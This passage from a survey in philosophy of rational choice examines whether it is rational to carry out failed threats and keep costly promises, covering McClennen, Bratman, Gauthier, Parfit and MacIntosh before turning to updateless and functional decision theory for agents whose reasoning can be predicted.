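McClennen believed that his theory supported carrying out threats. He wrote that a known capacity to do so, "even when they have failed to accomplish their purpose", makes threats more likely to work. In a note, he withdrew his 1977 objections to the economist James Buchanan's treatment of the problem. He still thought that some of Buchanan's examples, such as officials dealing with welfare recipients, raised separate questions of justice. He also thought that people who cooperate might do well to cultivate hostility towards those who exploit them. Each act of retaliation might do the person retaliating more harm than good, but the hostility would make it riskier to exploit cooperators.

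He had in mind a society with common rules, where people can see who breaks them and nobody knows which encounter will be the last. Carrying out a failed threat there helps to preserve the capacity that makes the next threat work, so even a sophisticated chooser will often have reason to do it. In the paradoxical case, no later threat is at stake, and the defence of carrying out the threat has to come from his general account of resolve.

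McClennen grants that resolve might be nothing more than an earlier self tyrannizing over later ones. He defends it only when a person's earlier and later selves cooperate and each does better than it would if they could not coordinate. Promises can meet this condition. In his example, two people get 3 each if they make no deal and 4 each if both keep one. The person who acts last could get 5 by cheating, leaving the other with 1. If she keeps her promise, she gets 4, which is less than 5 but more than the 3 she would have had if the other had expected her to cheat.

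The toxin drinker also meets the condition, since she ends 90 better off than she would have been without the intention, but the attacked defender who retaliates fails it, since she ends 10 worse off than she would have been without the threat. Of the defender's hundred possible later selves, fifty gain 100 each from her resolve, forty gain nothing, and the ten who must retaliate lose 10 each. The gains far exceed the losses, but they go only to selves who never have to retaliate, so by McClennen's own distinction her resolve looks more like tyranny than cooperation.

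The result changes if the device is for sale. McClennen's standard of comparison is the plan that a sophisticated chooser would settle for, and a sophisticated defender would buy the device. If attacked, she would then be at −115, so a resolute defender at −110 is 5 better off for having been resolute. Like the drinker, the resolute defender has gained from the plan and could gain more by abandoning it.

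This gives McClennen a defence of carrying out some failed threats, but a strange one, because whether the defender should retaliate would depend on whether she could have bought a machine before the attack that she did not buy. She should retaliate if the machine was available for 5, but not if nobody was selling one. It is hard to see why that should matter when she is deciding whether to add 10 to her losses. McClennen could avoid this problem by adding up the gains and losses of all the possible selves instead of requiring that each one gain, but he would then need some other way to tell cooperation from tyranny.

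### Bratman and the end of the plan

Bratman agrees with McClennen that plans matter in their own right, but he reaches the opposite verdict on the toxin. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he explains intentions by what they do for people with limited time and attention. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998) describes how people settle on partial plans in advance, fill in the details as they go and then carry them out. This lets them organise their own lives and coordinate with others, but only if they do not reopen every decision, as a family would if it booked a holiday and then compared destinations again each morning.

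In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman calls this resistance to reconsideration the stability of intention. Much of it comes from habit, because people usually carry on with a plan without asking whether they should. He judges these habits by their general effects, so carrying on can be rational even when reconsidering would have led to something better. He restricts this idea to avoid the charge of rule worship, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart brought against utilitarians who keep a rule even when they can see that breaking it would do more good.

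A generally useful habit of following settled plans is a poor reason for a defender to retaliate without reconsidering, even if an attack leaves her only minutes. A good habit would allow for reconsidering when the stakes are high. Small decisions are not worth reopening because thinking about them takes more effort than it is worth, but that can hardly be true of a decision to kill millions of people. Once she does reconsider, the habit does not settle whether she should retaliate.

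Bratman needed something more for temptation, because a tempted person often does reconsider. McClennen's example is someone who resolves in the morning to diet and abandons the resolution at dinner. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out Bratman's solution against two others. The sophisticated view judges by the agent's ranking at the time of action, so the dieter gives in. The strongly resolute view judges by her ranking when she made the resolution, which treats her rather like a machine locked into its plan. Bratman adds what he calls a no-regret condition. It has two parts:

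1. If she sticks with the plan, she will be glad of it when the plan is over.
2. If she does not, she will regret it then.

The dieter meets both parts, since the next morning she will be glad if she refused dessert and sorry if she ate it. She can therefore rationally refuse it, even though at dinner she would rather have it.

The toxin drinker meets neither condition. When her plan is over, she will have the million dollars whether or not she drank, so drinking will have made her ill for nothing, and she will have no regrets if she did not drink. Similarly, a defender who has no taste for revenge will not be glad to have retaliated and ended at −110 instead of −100, and she will not regret it if she held back.

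Bratman also accepts a principle linking intention to action, under which nobody can rationally form an intention by deliberating if she expects that she should abandon it when the time comes. His defender therefore cannot rationally form a sincere threat by deliberating. In 1987, as Levy reports, Bratman had concluded that the billionaire's offer gives a person reason to cause herself to have the intention, which is different from a reason to intend. In the example of the hundred attackers, his defender expects −60 unless she can find a way to cause herself to have the intention. McClennen would regard that as a serious drawback. Bratman accepts it because he thinks a planning agent still controls what she does when the time comes.

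Some critics of the no-regret condition are sympathetic to plans. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* presents a counterexample to the condition and proposes that commitment rests on a kind of trust in oneself. This proposal seems to help the defender no more than the no-regret condition does. She can trust that her earlier self judged well, since the threat was a good bet, and still know now, as her earlier self did not, that no threat would have stopped this attacker.

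### Reconsidering a failed policy

The philosopher Victoria Davion turned the point about reconsideration into a general rule for public policy. In *Souci et connexion dans l'éthique de la politique générale*, Davion (1995) considers a government that wants as few nuclear strikes as possible, to protect the environment. Under her reconsideration principle, a policy is justified by its consequences at any given time only if it is likely to bring some benefit then or later. Once deterrence has failed, retaliation brings none, so the policy loses that justification.

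Gauthier had presented the issue as a choice between judging single acts and judging whole policies. Davion thinks this misdescribes the issue, because one can judge whole policies and still reconsider them. She relies on the philosopher John Rawls, who explained why a court should not punish an innocent man even when doing so would deter crime. A policy of punishing the innocent would have terrible effects once people found out about it, so the court should judge the policy rather than the single act. But this argument concerns only future effects, so by Rawls's reasoning, a policy that stopped working should be changed.

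McClennen uses the same essay by Rawls to support the other side. Rawls held that people who take part in a practice give up the right to decide each case on its merits, and McClennen thinks resolute choice explains why they would agree to this. The two readings are compatible for ordinary practices, because people can refuse to make exceptions to a practice while it serves its purpose and abolish it when it does not. Retaliation after a failed threat is different because the policy has nothing left to accomplish by the time it requires anyone to retaliate.

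Davion's best argument is that to retaliate, the government would have to adopt the new aim of doing whatever it had said it would do. Its original aim has not changed, and holding back now serves that aim. She accuses Gauthier of replacing the worship of abstract principles with the worship of past decisions, and she thinks nobody who really cared about the environment would reason that way.

But Davion's principle has a drawback for people who care about the environment. A government known to follow it cannot make a sincere threat, and in the example it is attacked sixty times in a hundred instead of ten. If each attack and each counterstrike did equal damage, the resolute government would still cause or suffer only twenty strikes in a hundred cases, compared with sixty for one that follows her principle. She is right about what would serve the environment after an attack, but it is not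 clear that people devoted to protecting it would choose beforehand to be governed by her principle.

### Only present reasons

The act-by-act view can also rest on a general theory of rationality, which makes it harder to dismiss as a habit of economists. In *Time-slice rationality*, Brian Hedden (2015) argues that what a person ought to think at a given time depends only on her state at that time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines the view as holding that every fundamental requirement of rationality concerns how a person's attitudes fit together at one time, not across time.

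This sounds extreme, because ordinary standards of good reasoning seem to link a person's beliefs at different times. For example, people are supposed to revise yesterday's beliefs in the light of today's evidence. Hedden replaces that rule with one about what to believe given one's current evidence. He also replaces the rule of deferring to one's expected future opinions with a rule of deferring to anyone one takes to be an expert. On this view, a person should treat the opinions of her past and future selves as she would treat other people's.

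The defender's resolution then counts for no more than somebody else's would. Suppose she made the threat and died in the attack, and a successor with the same ends now holds her office. He must choose between outcomes worth −100 and −110. It would be odd to tell him to retaliate because his predecessor had sincerely intended to, or because intending to had been a good bet for her. On Hedden's view, her intention would give her no better reason to retaliate if she had survived. Defenders of resolute choice must either explain why the intention binds the person who formed it but not a successor who shares all her aims, or accept that it binds him too.

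They might answer that the theory leaves out something real. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* observes that completing a university degree takes a lasting commitment to a course of study. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one rule applies to reasoning over time, namely that people should fill in the details of their partial plans. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski points out that people criticise each other for how they form, revise and reconsider their attitudes, as well as for the attitudes they hold at a given moment. He thinks that the rules for forming, revising and reconsidering attitudes govern processes, and that Hedden's arguments do not affect them.

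These replies may well succeed against Hedden without helping the resolute defender. A rule about filling in plans does not apply to a plan that already specifies exactly what to do. A rule about when to reconsider might forbid her to reopen the question on a whim, but she has just learned that the threat could not deter her attacker. McClennen needs a much more specific rule, requiring her to carry out a plan even after its benefits have become unobtainable.

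## Gauthier limits his own view: promises yes, most threats no (1994 to 2013)

Gauthier eventually came to think that the rule for keeping promises does not extend to most threats. In *Assure and Threaten*, he still argues that a rational person keeps a promise that has become disadvantageous, but he gives up his defence of nuclear retaliation. He admitted to some embarrassment, having defended deterrence more than once, but was not altogether unhappy about the change.

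### A promise that has paid off

Gauthier begins with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready to harvest next week, and her neighbour's a week after that. Each would do better if they harvested both crops together. The neighbour will help her only if he expects her to help him in return. But she is selling her farm and retiring to Florida once the harvest is in, she is indifferent to him, and she is a poor liar. Suppose that harvesting alone is worth 5 to her, getting his help and returning it is worth 8, and getting his help without returning it is worth 10. On the act-by-act view, she would not return his help once she had it. The neighbour expects this, so he does not help her, and she ends up with 5.

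Gauthier thinks something is wrong with a theory of rationality that keeps her from getting 8. An economist might say that 5 is the best a rational person in her position can get, though a better liar or someone who cared about keeping her word could get more. Gauthier argues that her lack of talent for deceit limits what she can do, whereas her rationality only determines which of the acts open to her she chooses. She can help her neighbour, so she could get the 8.

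Under Gauthier's new rule, when the time comes to help, the farmer must set aside any act that she could not have been intending when she gave her assurance. Buying a plane ticket to Boston does not commit anyone in this way, because people can buy tickets with no intention of flying. But nobody can sincerely assure a neighbour of help while intending not to help him, so the farmer must set aside the option of leaving for Florida early. The rule binds her only if keeping the commitment leaves her better off than she would have expected to be without it. Returning the help gives her 8, and without the assurance she would have had 5, so she should return it. Gauthier speaks of assurances to keep the moral associations of the word "promise" out of the argument.

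Someone might reply that she can get the help and still leave early if the weight of her reasons changes. Her strongest reason when she gives the assurance is that returning the help is part of the best plan she can choose, but by the time his crops are ready, it is the work she would avoid by leaving. Gauthier answers that she would foresee this change. If she knows she will have a decisive reason to leave, she cannot sincerely tell her neighbour that she will stay.

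She could still try to make herself irrational, or acquire a false belief about what is rational, a proposal Gauthier associates with Parfit. Gauthier thinks it rests on a mistaken comparison between acting and believing, because particular acts have no standard of their own in the way that beliefs have truth. He thinks the agent's aim is the standard for judging her way of deciding, which affects her life through the acts it leads to and the opportunities it opens up, such as her neighbour's help. Parfit could reply that if her aim is what matters, it is strange not to judge the act itself by that aim.

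Drinking the toxin passes Gauthier's test too, because the woman who drinks is still 90 better off than if she had never formed the intention. Gauthier answers those who think it mad to drink by describing a device that keeps her strapped to a couch overnight with a tube in her mouth, until a time lock releases the toxin in the morning. If nothing else would convince the billionaire, the million would surely be worth a bad night as well as a day's illness. Making up her mind to drink gets her the same million without the bad night. He thinks it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". Parfit could agree and still think it irrational to drink.

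### The threat to let the lane go

Gauthier's story about threats also concerns two farms. A farmer and her neighbour, whose farm is further down the same lane, have always shared the upkeep of the stretch they both use to reach the public road. He now proposes to stop contributing, because she will need to maintain that stretch anyway. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he does.

Suppose a usable lane is worth 10 to each of them and its upkeep costs 6, or 3 each if they share it. She gets 7 if he keeps sharing, 4 if she maintains the lane alone, and 0 if she lets it go. If he stops despite her threat and she carries it out, she gets 0, but she would have had 4 if she had never made it. The threat therefore fails the test that the harvest passed, and she should back down and maintain the lane alone. Because she can foresee this, she cannot make the threat sincerely.

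The same result holds for every ordinary threat made on its own. Gauthier counts something as a threat here only if carrying it out would leave the person who made it worse off than giving in would. If the farmer tells her neighbour that she won't help with his harvest unless he helps with hers, she is not threatening him, because she would lose nothing by refusing. Schelling would have called that a warning. Anyone who has to carry out a threat ends up worse off than if she had never made it, unless she misjudged beforehand what she would lose by it.

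By the time the farmer has to honour her assurance, it has worked, because her neighbour has helped her. The defender has to decide whether to carry out her threat only if it has failed. So the farmer who returns the help has benefited from her assurance, whereas the defender who retaliates has gained nothing from her threat. She ends up at −110, compared with the −60 she could have expected without a threat.

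Gauthier's answer to this in 1984 was that the defender knew from the start that her threat might fail, so its failure gave her no reason to reconsider. Ten years later, he thought she does learn something from the attack. She made the threat believing it was her best course, and now she knows it was not. If she retaliates, she disregards this knowledge. The farmer learns nothing of the kind when her neighbour turns up to help, because her assurance has worked as she wanted. Vorobej and MacIntosh had made a similar point against Gauthier, arguing that the attack changes which disposition is best.

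The defender calculated correctly, though, and has only learned that she lost her bet. A gambler who loses still owes her stake, even if she judged the odds correctly, and Gauthier could have said in 1984 that the defender is likewise bound to retaliate. But paying the stake benefits the winner, while the case assumes that retaliation benefits nobody.

### A gamble on the harvest

Gauthier's test is harder to accept because it rules out some promises worth making, as well as threats. Gauthier shows this by making the harvest risky for the farmer. If her neighbour helps and she returns his help, she has an 80% chance of ending with 8 and a 20% chance of ending with 0, and she finds out which after he has helped. Her expected benefit is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, more than the 5 she would get alone, so it seems rational to assure him that she will return his help.

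If she is unlucky, returning the help would leave her with 0, which is worse than 5, so the test does not require her to return it and she leaves for Florida. She can therefore sincerely assure her neighbour only that she will return his help if she is lucky. For him, mutual help is worth 10, helping without return 0, and harvesting alone 9. Her limited assurance is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, so he prefers to harvest alone. She gets 5 and he gets 9, although they could have expected 6.4 and 10 if she had been able to commit to returning his help whether or not she was lucky.

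Gauthier took this problem seriously. He could have avoided it by returning to his earlier rule, under which an agent asks only whether the assurance was rational given what she knew when she gave it. But that rule would also make nuclear retaliation rational again. Finkelstein later dealt with such cases by counting a past chance of benefit as a benefit. Gauthier looked for a solution in the larger plans to which individual promises and threats belong.

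### Threats as a policy

A company may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating in a particular case may lose money, even counting the effect on the company's reputation. Gauthier thinks the company should still retaliate if having the policy has left it better off overall than it would have been otherwise. He compares having the policy with never having had it, because the policy covers both making threats and carrying them out.

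Suppose the defender deals with ten rivals in turn, each from the same mix as before, and none can learn how she treated the others. Without threats, she can expect six attacks and a total of −600. Suppose that with a policy of sincere threats, only one rival attacks. If she retaliates, her total is −110. She has done worse in that one dealing than if she had never made the threat, but over all ten she is 490 better off than she could have expected without the policy. Retaliating therefore passes the test. It would pass even with five attacks, which would leave her at −550.

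The policy also makes it rational to keep the risky promise. If the farmer stayed on and made the same kind of bargain ten times, eight good harvests and two bad ones would give her 64, compared with 50 for working alone. She should then return the help even in a bad year, and her neighbours can rely on her to do so.

On this solution, whether a defender should retaliate depends on what else she has done. If two defenders make the same threat and suffer the same attack, only the one with nine earlier successes should retaliate. It is also unclear which threats belong to a single policy. Gauthier's test could give different answers depending on whether a government's successful threats against smugglers are part of the same policy as its threats against a nuclear rival.

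The act-by-act objection also applies here. If the defender does not retaliate in the tenth dealing, she keeps everything she got from the first nine and ends at −100 instead of −110. Gauthier answers that she could not have adopted the policy while intending to make this exception. He gives the same answer about the harvest, and it will persuade only those who accept it there.

He adds that threats may work only against people who are not fully rational, because it may be rational to resist anyone who has a policy of threatening, as Burt might resist Abigail's blackmail. Promises avoid this weakness, since nobody has reason to protect himself against a neighbour who returns his help.

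Gauthier now agrees with Kavka that in a one-off case, retaliating would be irrational and a rational defender cannot sincerely threaten it. But he still thinks retaliating can be rational in a series of dealings, even when it has no effect on later ones.

### Threats too terrible to mean

Some threats fail the test even as part of a policy. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would be utterly disastrous for its maker. Suppose that out of every 1,000 potential attackers, only 1 now attacks regardless and 599 attack only if they expect no retaliation, and that the defender would lose 10,000 by retaliating. Without a threat, she still expects −60 in each dealing. With a sincere threat, she expects 0.001 × −10,100 = −10.1, and there is a 99% chance that she would never have to carry it out in ten dealings.

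But suppose one rival does attack. If she retaliates, she ends at −10,100, when she could have expected −600 without any policy. The loss is far greater than anything the policy has gained her, so retaliating fails the test. She can foresee this when she chooses her policy, so as a rational agent she can't sincerely include the threat. Rivals who can tell will attack her six times in ten.

On these figures, a single failure would pass the test if the policy covered about 170 dealings, since 170 × 60 is more than 10,100. Whether a threat is apocalyptic therefore depends on the benefits of the policy it belongs to. A threat of nuclear war is apocalyptic under almost any policy, because a government can hardly expect to gain enough from its other threats to make up for the destruction of its country.

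The defender gives up almost 50 points in every dealing because she is rational, the same objection Gauthier had raised against the act-by-act view. He accepts that his theory does not fully solve the problem. His earlier theory does not solve it either, because a defender who carries out an apocalyptic threat knows that she is heading for disaster, which is contrary to her aim. What looks best before an attack can differ from what looks best afterwards, and he concludes that no account of reasons can make an agent's acts best from both points of view. He offers his account as a beginning that lets people make the commitments whose benefits outweigh the burden of keeping them.

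Kroon's work suggests that Gauthier may be too strict about milder threats. In *Imaginative Motivation* (*Utilitas*, 2009), Kroon returns to the woman who threatens to leave her cheating partner, a threat he calls "non-apocalyptic", and argues again that imagination can help her mean it. On Gauthier's test, she could make the threat sincerely only as part of a policy that had benefited her overall, and few people have been cheated on by enough partners to have such a policy. Whether she should act on the intention is a separate question.

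### A bomb and a coconut

Parfit doubted that Gauthier could find any principle that supports promises without also supporting absurd acts. In *Bombs and Coconuts*, he imagines two men on an island who can read each other's intentions. The first has become someone who always carries out his threats, and he hopes to enslave the second by threatening to set off a bomb. The second protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This is a reasonable gamble, but then the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut.

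Parfit distinguishes three principles that Gauthier might hold:

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.
- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now.

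Principle (A) implies that the islander should keep his coconut and die, because becoming a threat-ignorer was a good bet when he made it. Gauthier once accepted this, writing "We are unmoved", but later retreated to (B). Under (B), the islander can hand over the coconut, because he now knows that ignoring threats has not made his life go better.

Parfit then changed the story so that the islander would have died earlier if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, because it gave him extra time, so (B) implies that he should now refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he will die. Some people might choose death over slavery, so Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach and the islander will go free if he gives up the coconut.

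Gauthier's test for policies closely resembles (B), and his exclusion of apocalyptic threats does not solve this problem. Dying now is a disaster for the islander, but he would have done worse without his policy, because he would already be dead. Gauthier allows people to reconsider a policy after an unexpected change, and he could say that the rescue party's arrival is one. But the islander might have thought of rescue when he hardened himself against threats, and decided that any exception would make him easier to enslave.

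He might instead have become someone who ignores threats unless ignoring them would be disastrous. Parfit replies that Gauthier himself thought such an exception could make the disposition less useful beforehand. Also, if people may build exceptions into this disposition, they may build them into trustworthiness too, and then they could break any promise that became too burdensome to keep.

Principle (C) gives the right answer on the island, because ignoring threats is no longer good for the islander, and for the man who drugs himself to frustrate a robber. But it undermines promises. Trustworthiness benefits the farmer while she is persuading her neighbour to help, but once he has helped, she would do better without it, at least until she gets to Florida. The results for the earlier examples are as follows, treating the apocalyptic threat as part of a policy that covers ten dealings.

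| | Return the neighbour's help | Retaliate after a single failed threat | Retaliate after one failure in ten dealings | Carry out an apocalyptic threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (B) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| (C) | No | No | Yes, unless no dealings remain | No |

Only (B) gives the results Gauthier wanted in 1994, because it counts past benefits. Parfit grants that this has some appeal for promises, since people who have gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to stay trustworthy when it becomes a burden. He sees no appeal in the case of the islander, who is about to die because of a disposition that once saved his life.

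The difference may come from fairness, since the neighbour has done a day's work and is owed something in return, while the man with the bomb is owed nothing. If that is why returning the help seems right, the example supports Gauthier less than it appears to, because he wanted to show that returning it is rational even for a farmer who cares nothing about fairness.

### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh thinks Gauthier went wrong by assuming that the agent's desires stay the same. In his 1991 article, MacIntosh had proposed that the defender should come to want to retaliate, which would make retaliation rational on the ordinary view. To show what is missing from Gauthier's account, he imagines a man who puts a slow poison in someone's soup and then has a change of heart. There is no antidote, and the victim dies. The poisoner killed freely, but once the victim had drunk the soup, the poisoner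 was no longer choosing to kill him. In the same way, a defender whom an earlier resolution compels to retaliate does not choose retaliation after the attack, whereas a defender who wants to retaliate does.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, extends the criticism to Gauthier's newer theory. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer can form a new intention to leave at once. Forming and acting on it gives her 10 instead of 8, so it passes Gauthier's own test. MacIntosh concludes that the 1994 theory does not support even promises. Gauthier had once replied to this kind of objection in a letter, saying that someone whose commitments lapsed in this way would not be deliberating in the most useful way for her, because others would know her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees but thinks the problem will recur as long as she judges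 her intentions by the same unchanging desires.

MacIntosh also questions the line between promises and threats. A farmer who returns help gives up 2 points at that moment, and a defender who retaliates gives up 10. He asks why, if it can be rational to give up the 2, it can't be rational to give up the 10. The farmer is at least better off than if she had made no commitment, and the defender is not. But a defender who refuses to make a threat gives up an excellent chance of peace, and her only consolation is that she will never have to retaliate. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's new theory amounts to avoiding the worst possible outcome and his old one to choosing the best bet, and that intuition does not settle which is better.

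MacIntosh argues that the new theory contradicts itself. Suppose a defender who cannot form the intention to retaliate could have someone brainwash her into wanting revenge. This would serve her aim, so it is rational. But it would give her the intention to do something the theory counts as irrational, so he thinks the theory must also forbid it.

Anyone who judges the two acts separately, as Lewis and Parfit do, can accept this without contradiction. Arranging the brainwashing can be rational even if the resulting intention is not, just as it was rational for the man facing the robber to take the drug. MacIntosh's argument also needs the premise that it is irrational to bring about an irrational intention in oneself, and Parfit's example is a good reason to doubt that premise. The objection is still awkward for Gauthier, though. He complained that on the ordinary view people have to outwit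 their own rationality, but on his own view a defender would have to do the same to make an apocalyptic threat.

On MacIntosh's theory, her desires have changed by the time she has to retaliate, so she need not outwit herself. She still wants to minimize harm, except harm she would have to inflict to carry out a deterrent threat. Because this exception is narrow, she need not become a monster. The theory also allows apocalyptic threats, since making one (worth −10.1) serves her original desire better than making none (worth −60). Each choice serves the desires she has when she makes it, so MacIntosh believes he has met Gauthier's standard better than Gauthier did.

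In one qualification, Gauthier says that the defender would not retaliate if she discovered that her threat could never have made this attacker less likely to attack. This causes a problem in the example of the hundred attackers. If everyone recognises a sincere threat, only the ten whom no threat would have stopped will attack. She would therefore never retaliate, and the fifty, who can work this out, would attack too. The theory avoids this if a threat makes every possible attacker somewhat less likely to attack. Otherwise, to deter the fifty, she has to want revenge on anyone who attacks, including people she could never have deterred.

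It is harder to explain how she would come to want it. MacIntosh accepts that someone might need a hypnotist or a pill, but he thinks a fully rational person's desires would change without help whenever the change served her existing desires. He compares this to the way beliefs change in response to evidence, and to the way someone who wants an end comes to want the means to it. He argues that if reason requires the change, a rational person needs nothing else to bring it about.

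The comparison with belief seems to favour his opponents, who had pointed out that a reward for believing something is not evidence for it. The comparison with means and ends is better, but it shows only that the defender would want to have the new desire. A guest who knows his host will serve olives every evening has good reason to want to like them, but that may not make them taste any better to him. Many people do develop useful desires over time, through habit or the company they keep, but that takes more than seeing that the desire would be useful.

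## Decision theories for agents whose reasoning can be predicted (2009 to 2026)

People cannot easily acquire resolve just because it would be useful, and others cannot easily check whether they have it. But a programmer can write "retaliate if attacked" into a computer program, and a rival who obtains the code, or runs a copy of it, can find out what the program would do before deciding whether to attack. The program's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, is then enough to deter the rival without a threat or a sincere intention to retaliate.

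From 2009 on, several writers interested in AI developed theories of rational choice for agents whose reasoning can be predicted. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. These theories imply that a rational defender will often carry out a failed threat, as Gauthier argued in 1984.

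These theories were a response to causal decision theory, the most popular version of the act-by-act view, which ranks acts by what they would cause. Retaliating cannot prevent an attack that has already happened, so a causal decision theorist compares −110 for retaliating with −100 for not retaliating, and does not retaliate.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined an AI's decision algorithm that knows its own source code, receives all its memories and sensory input as a string of data, and has to return an output. He proposed that the algorithm should consider how each possible output would affect every program that runs it, or an equivalent algorithm, on the same input. He counted the physical world as such a program. A rival who predicts the algorithm by working through its steps is part of that world,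 so the rival's prediction is one of the effects the algorithm should consider.

An agent normally discards the possibilities that new evidence rules out and chooses based on those that remain. Dai's algorithm instead uses its input only to find out which part of its policy applies. It scores that part by its effects across all the possibilities it started with, including those the input has excluded. This approach came to be called updateless decision theory.

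Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov had introduced on LessWrong in March 2009. A very reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that starts with $100 and has a policy of paying ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. Dai's agent therefore pays, although when asked it already knows that the coin landed heads and that paying will bring it nothing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that a causal decision theorist would see the value of agreeing in advance to pay, but would refuse when the time came.

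This case resembles a failed threat more closely than the toxin or the harvest does. Gauthier's farmer is still better off after returning her neighbour's help than if she had made no commitment. The agent that pays on heads ends up with nothing, but would have had $100 if it had been disposed to refuse. Like the attacked defender, it must choose whether to accept a loss after its gamble has failed.

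McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the rule formally. Before receiving any input, the agent gives each possible policy f the score

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the possible courses of events E. M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E assuming it follows f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent picks the policy with the highest score and then responds to each input as that policy prescribes.

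### Commitment without a device

Yudkowsky and Soares developed a closely related view in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), and Levinstein and Soares brought it into an academic journal with *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). A functional decision theorist treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

The paper illustrates this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if both work and one shows 7,336, the other will too. An agent and someone who accurately models her reasoning are related in the same way. The paper calls this relation subjunctive dependence, and it holds between any two things whose behaviour depends on the same function. Coincidental similarities do not count, because if both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one would not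 change the colour of the other.

The standard test is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because her choice cannot change what is already in them. A functional decision theorist imagines the prediction changing along with her choice. She takes only the closed box because she expects $990,000 from doing so and $11,000 from taking both.

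A variant of an example from Parfit shows how this bears on commitments. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He cannot make her pay, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose that death is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and that he misjudges honest and dishonest passengers equally often. Her expected loss is $10,990 if she would pay and $990,000 if she would not, because he would then nearly always leave her behind. A functional decision theorist would pay on reaching the city. A causal decision theorist would keep her money, so the driver will probably leave her in the desert.

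Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that agents who follow their theory act as they would have committed themselves to act, without arranging anything in advance. If attackers could predict her, a defender who reasoned this way would need no device to force her to retaliate.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think a theory of rationality should endorse its own use. A causal decision theorist who expects others to predict her has reason to turn herself into a different kind of agent. Parfit had denied that this is a defect in a theory. They disagree, and call a way of deciding "rational" only if the best theory would tell people to adopt it.

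### The defender's policy

The defender compares two policies, retaliating if attacked and not retaliating. If attackers can read her policy, retaliating scores −11 and not retaliating scores −60, as before, so she retaliates. The attack proves that her attacker is one of the ten whom no policy would have stopped, but the −11 already accounts for those ten.

If attackers cannot read her policy and all assume she would not retaliate, sixty in a hundred attack whatever her policy is, and the verdict reverses. It also reverses if they all assume she would retaliate, because ten in a hundred then attack whatever her policy is.

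| | Retaliate if attacked | Do not retaliate | Updateless verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers read her policy | −11 | −60 | Retaliate |
| All assume she would not retaliate | −66 | −60 | Do not retaliate |
| All assume she would retaliate | −11 | −10 | Do not retaliate |

The verdict depends on whether the policy affects the attack. If it does not, willingness to retaliate deters nobody, and each retaliation loses 10. But retaliating can be better even if only some attackers can read her policy. If a share q of the fifty can read it and the rest assume that she would not retaliate, retaliating scores −66 + 55q, as it did for the resolute defender. This is better than −60 if q is more than about 11%.

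In general, she should retaliate if doing so reduces the probability of attack by more than one-eleventh. Gauthier set the same condition for a rational threat in 1984, with the same one-eleventh threshold. Like him, the new theories hold that what was best beforehand determines what to do afterwards, and they face the same objection from the act-by-act view.

But they don't use his link between intention and act. Updateless choice has no separate step of forming an intention, so Kavka's question of whether a rational agent could form one does not arise. McClennen's resolute chooser carries out a plan because she adopted it, but the updateless defender doesn't need to have made a plan. A defender who had never considered being attacked would still ask which policy scores best and follow it, as long as attackers could have worked out that she would.

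Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among the forerunners of their theory. The article supports their view that the passenger driven out of the desert should pay, since she has gained far more than she gives up. But on single threats, updateless choice agrees with the view Gauthier abandoned in that article, since it does not depend on whether the defender is better off than if she had made no threat.

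It can make exceptions where they do no harm. If the defender could recognise the ten by their uniforms, her best policy would be to retaliate against anyone else. This would deter the fifty, so she would never have to retaliate, and her score would be −10. She cannot identify the ten by the attack itself, because she would then never retaliate. MacIntosh's qualification had the same problem.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

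Yudkowsky and Soares apply their theory to the target of a threat in two blackmail cases. In one, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay.

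Someone who pays on receiving the letter gets it only when the house has no termites. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good a sign they are, so it recommends paying. But paying has no effect on termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, an agent who would pay expects to lose $10,990, compared with $10,000 for an agent who would refuse. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse. The letter isn't really a threat, because the predictor will do nothing to the house if the agent refuses.

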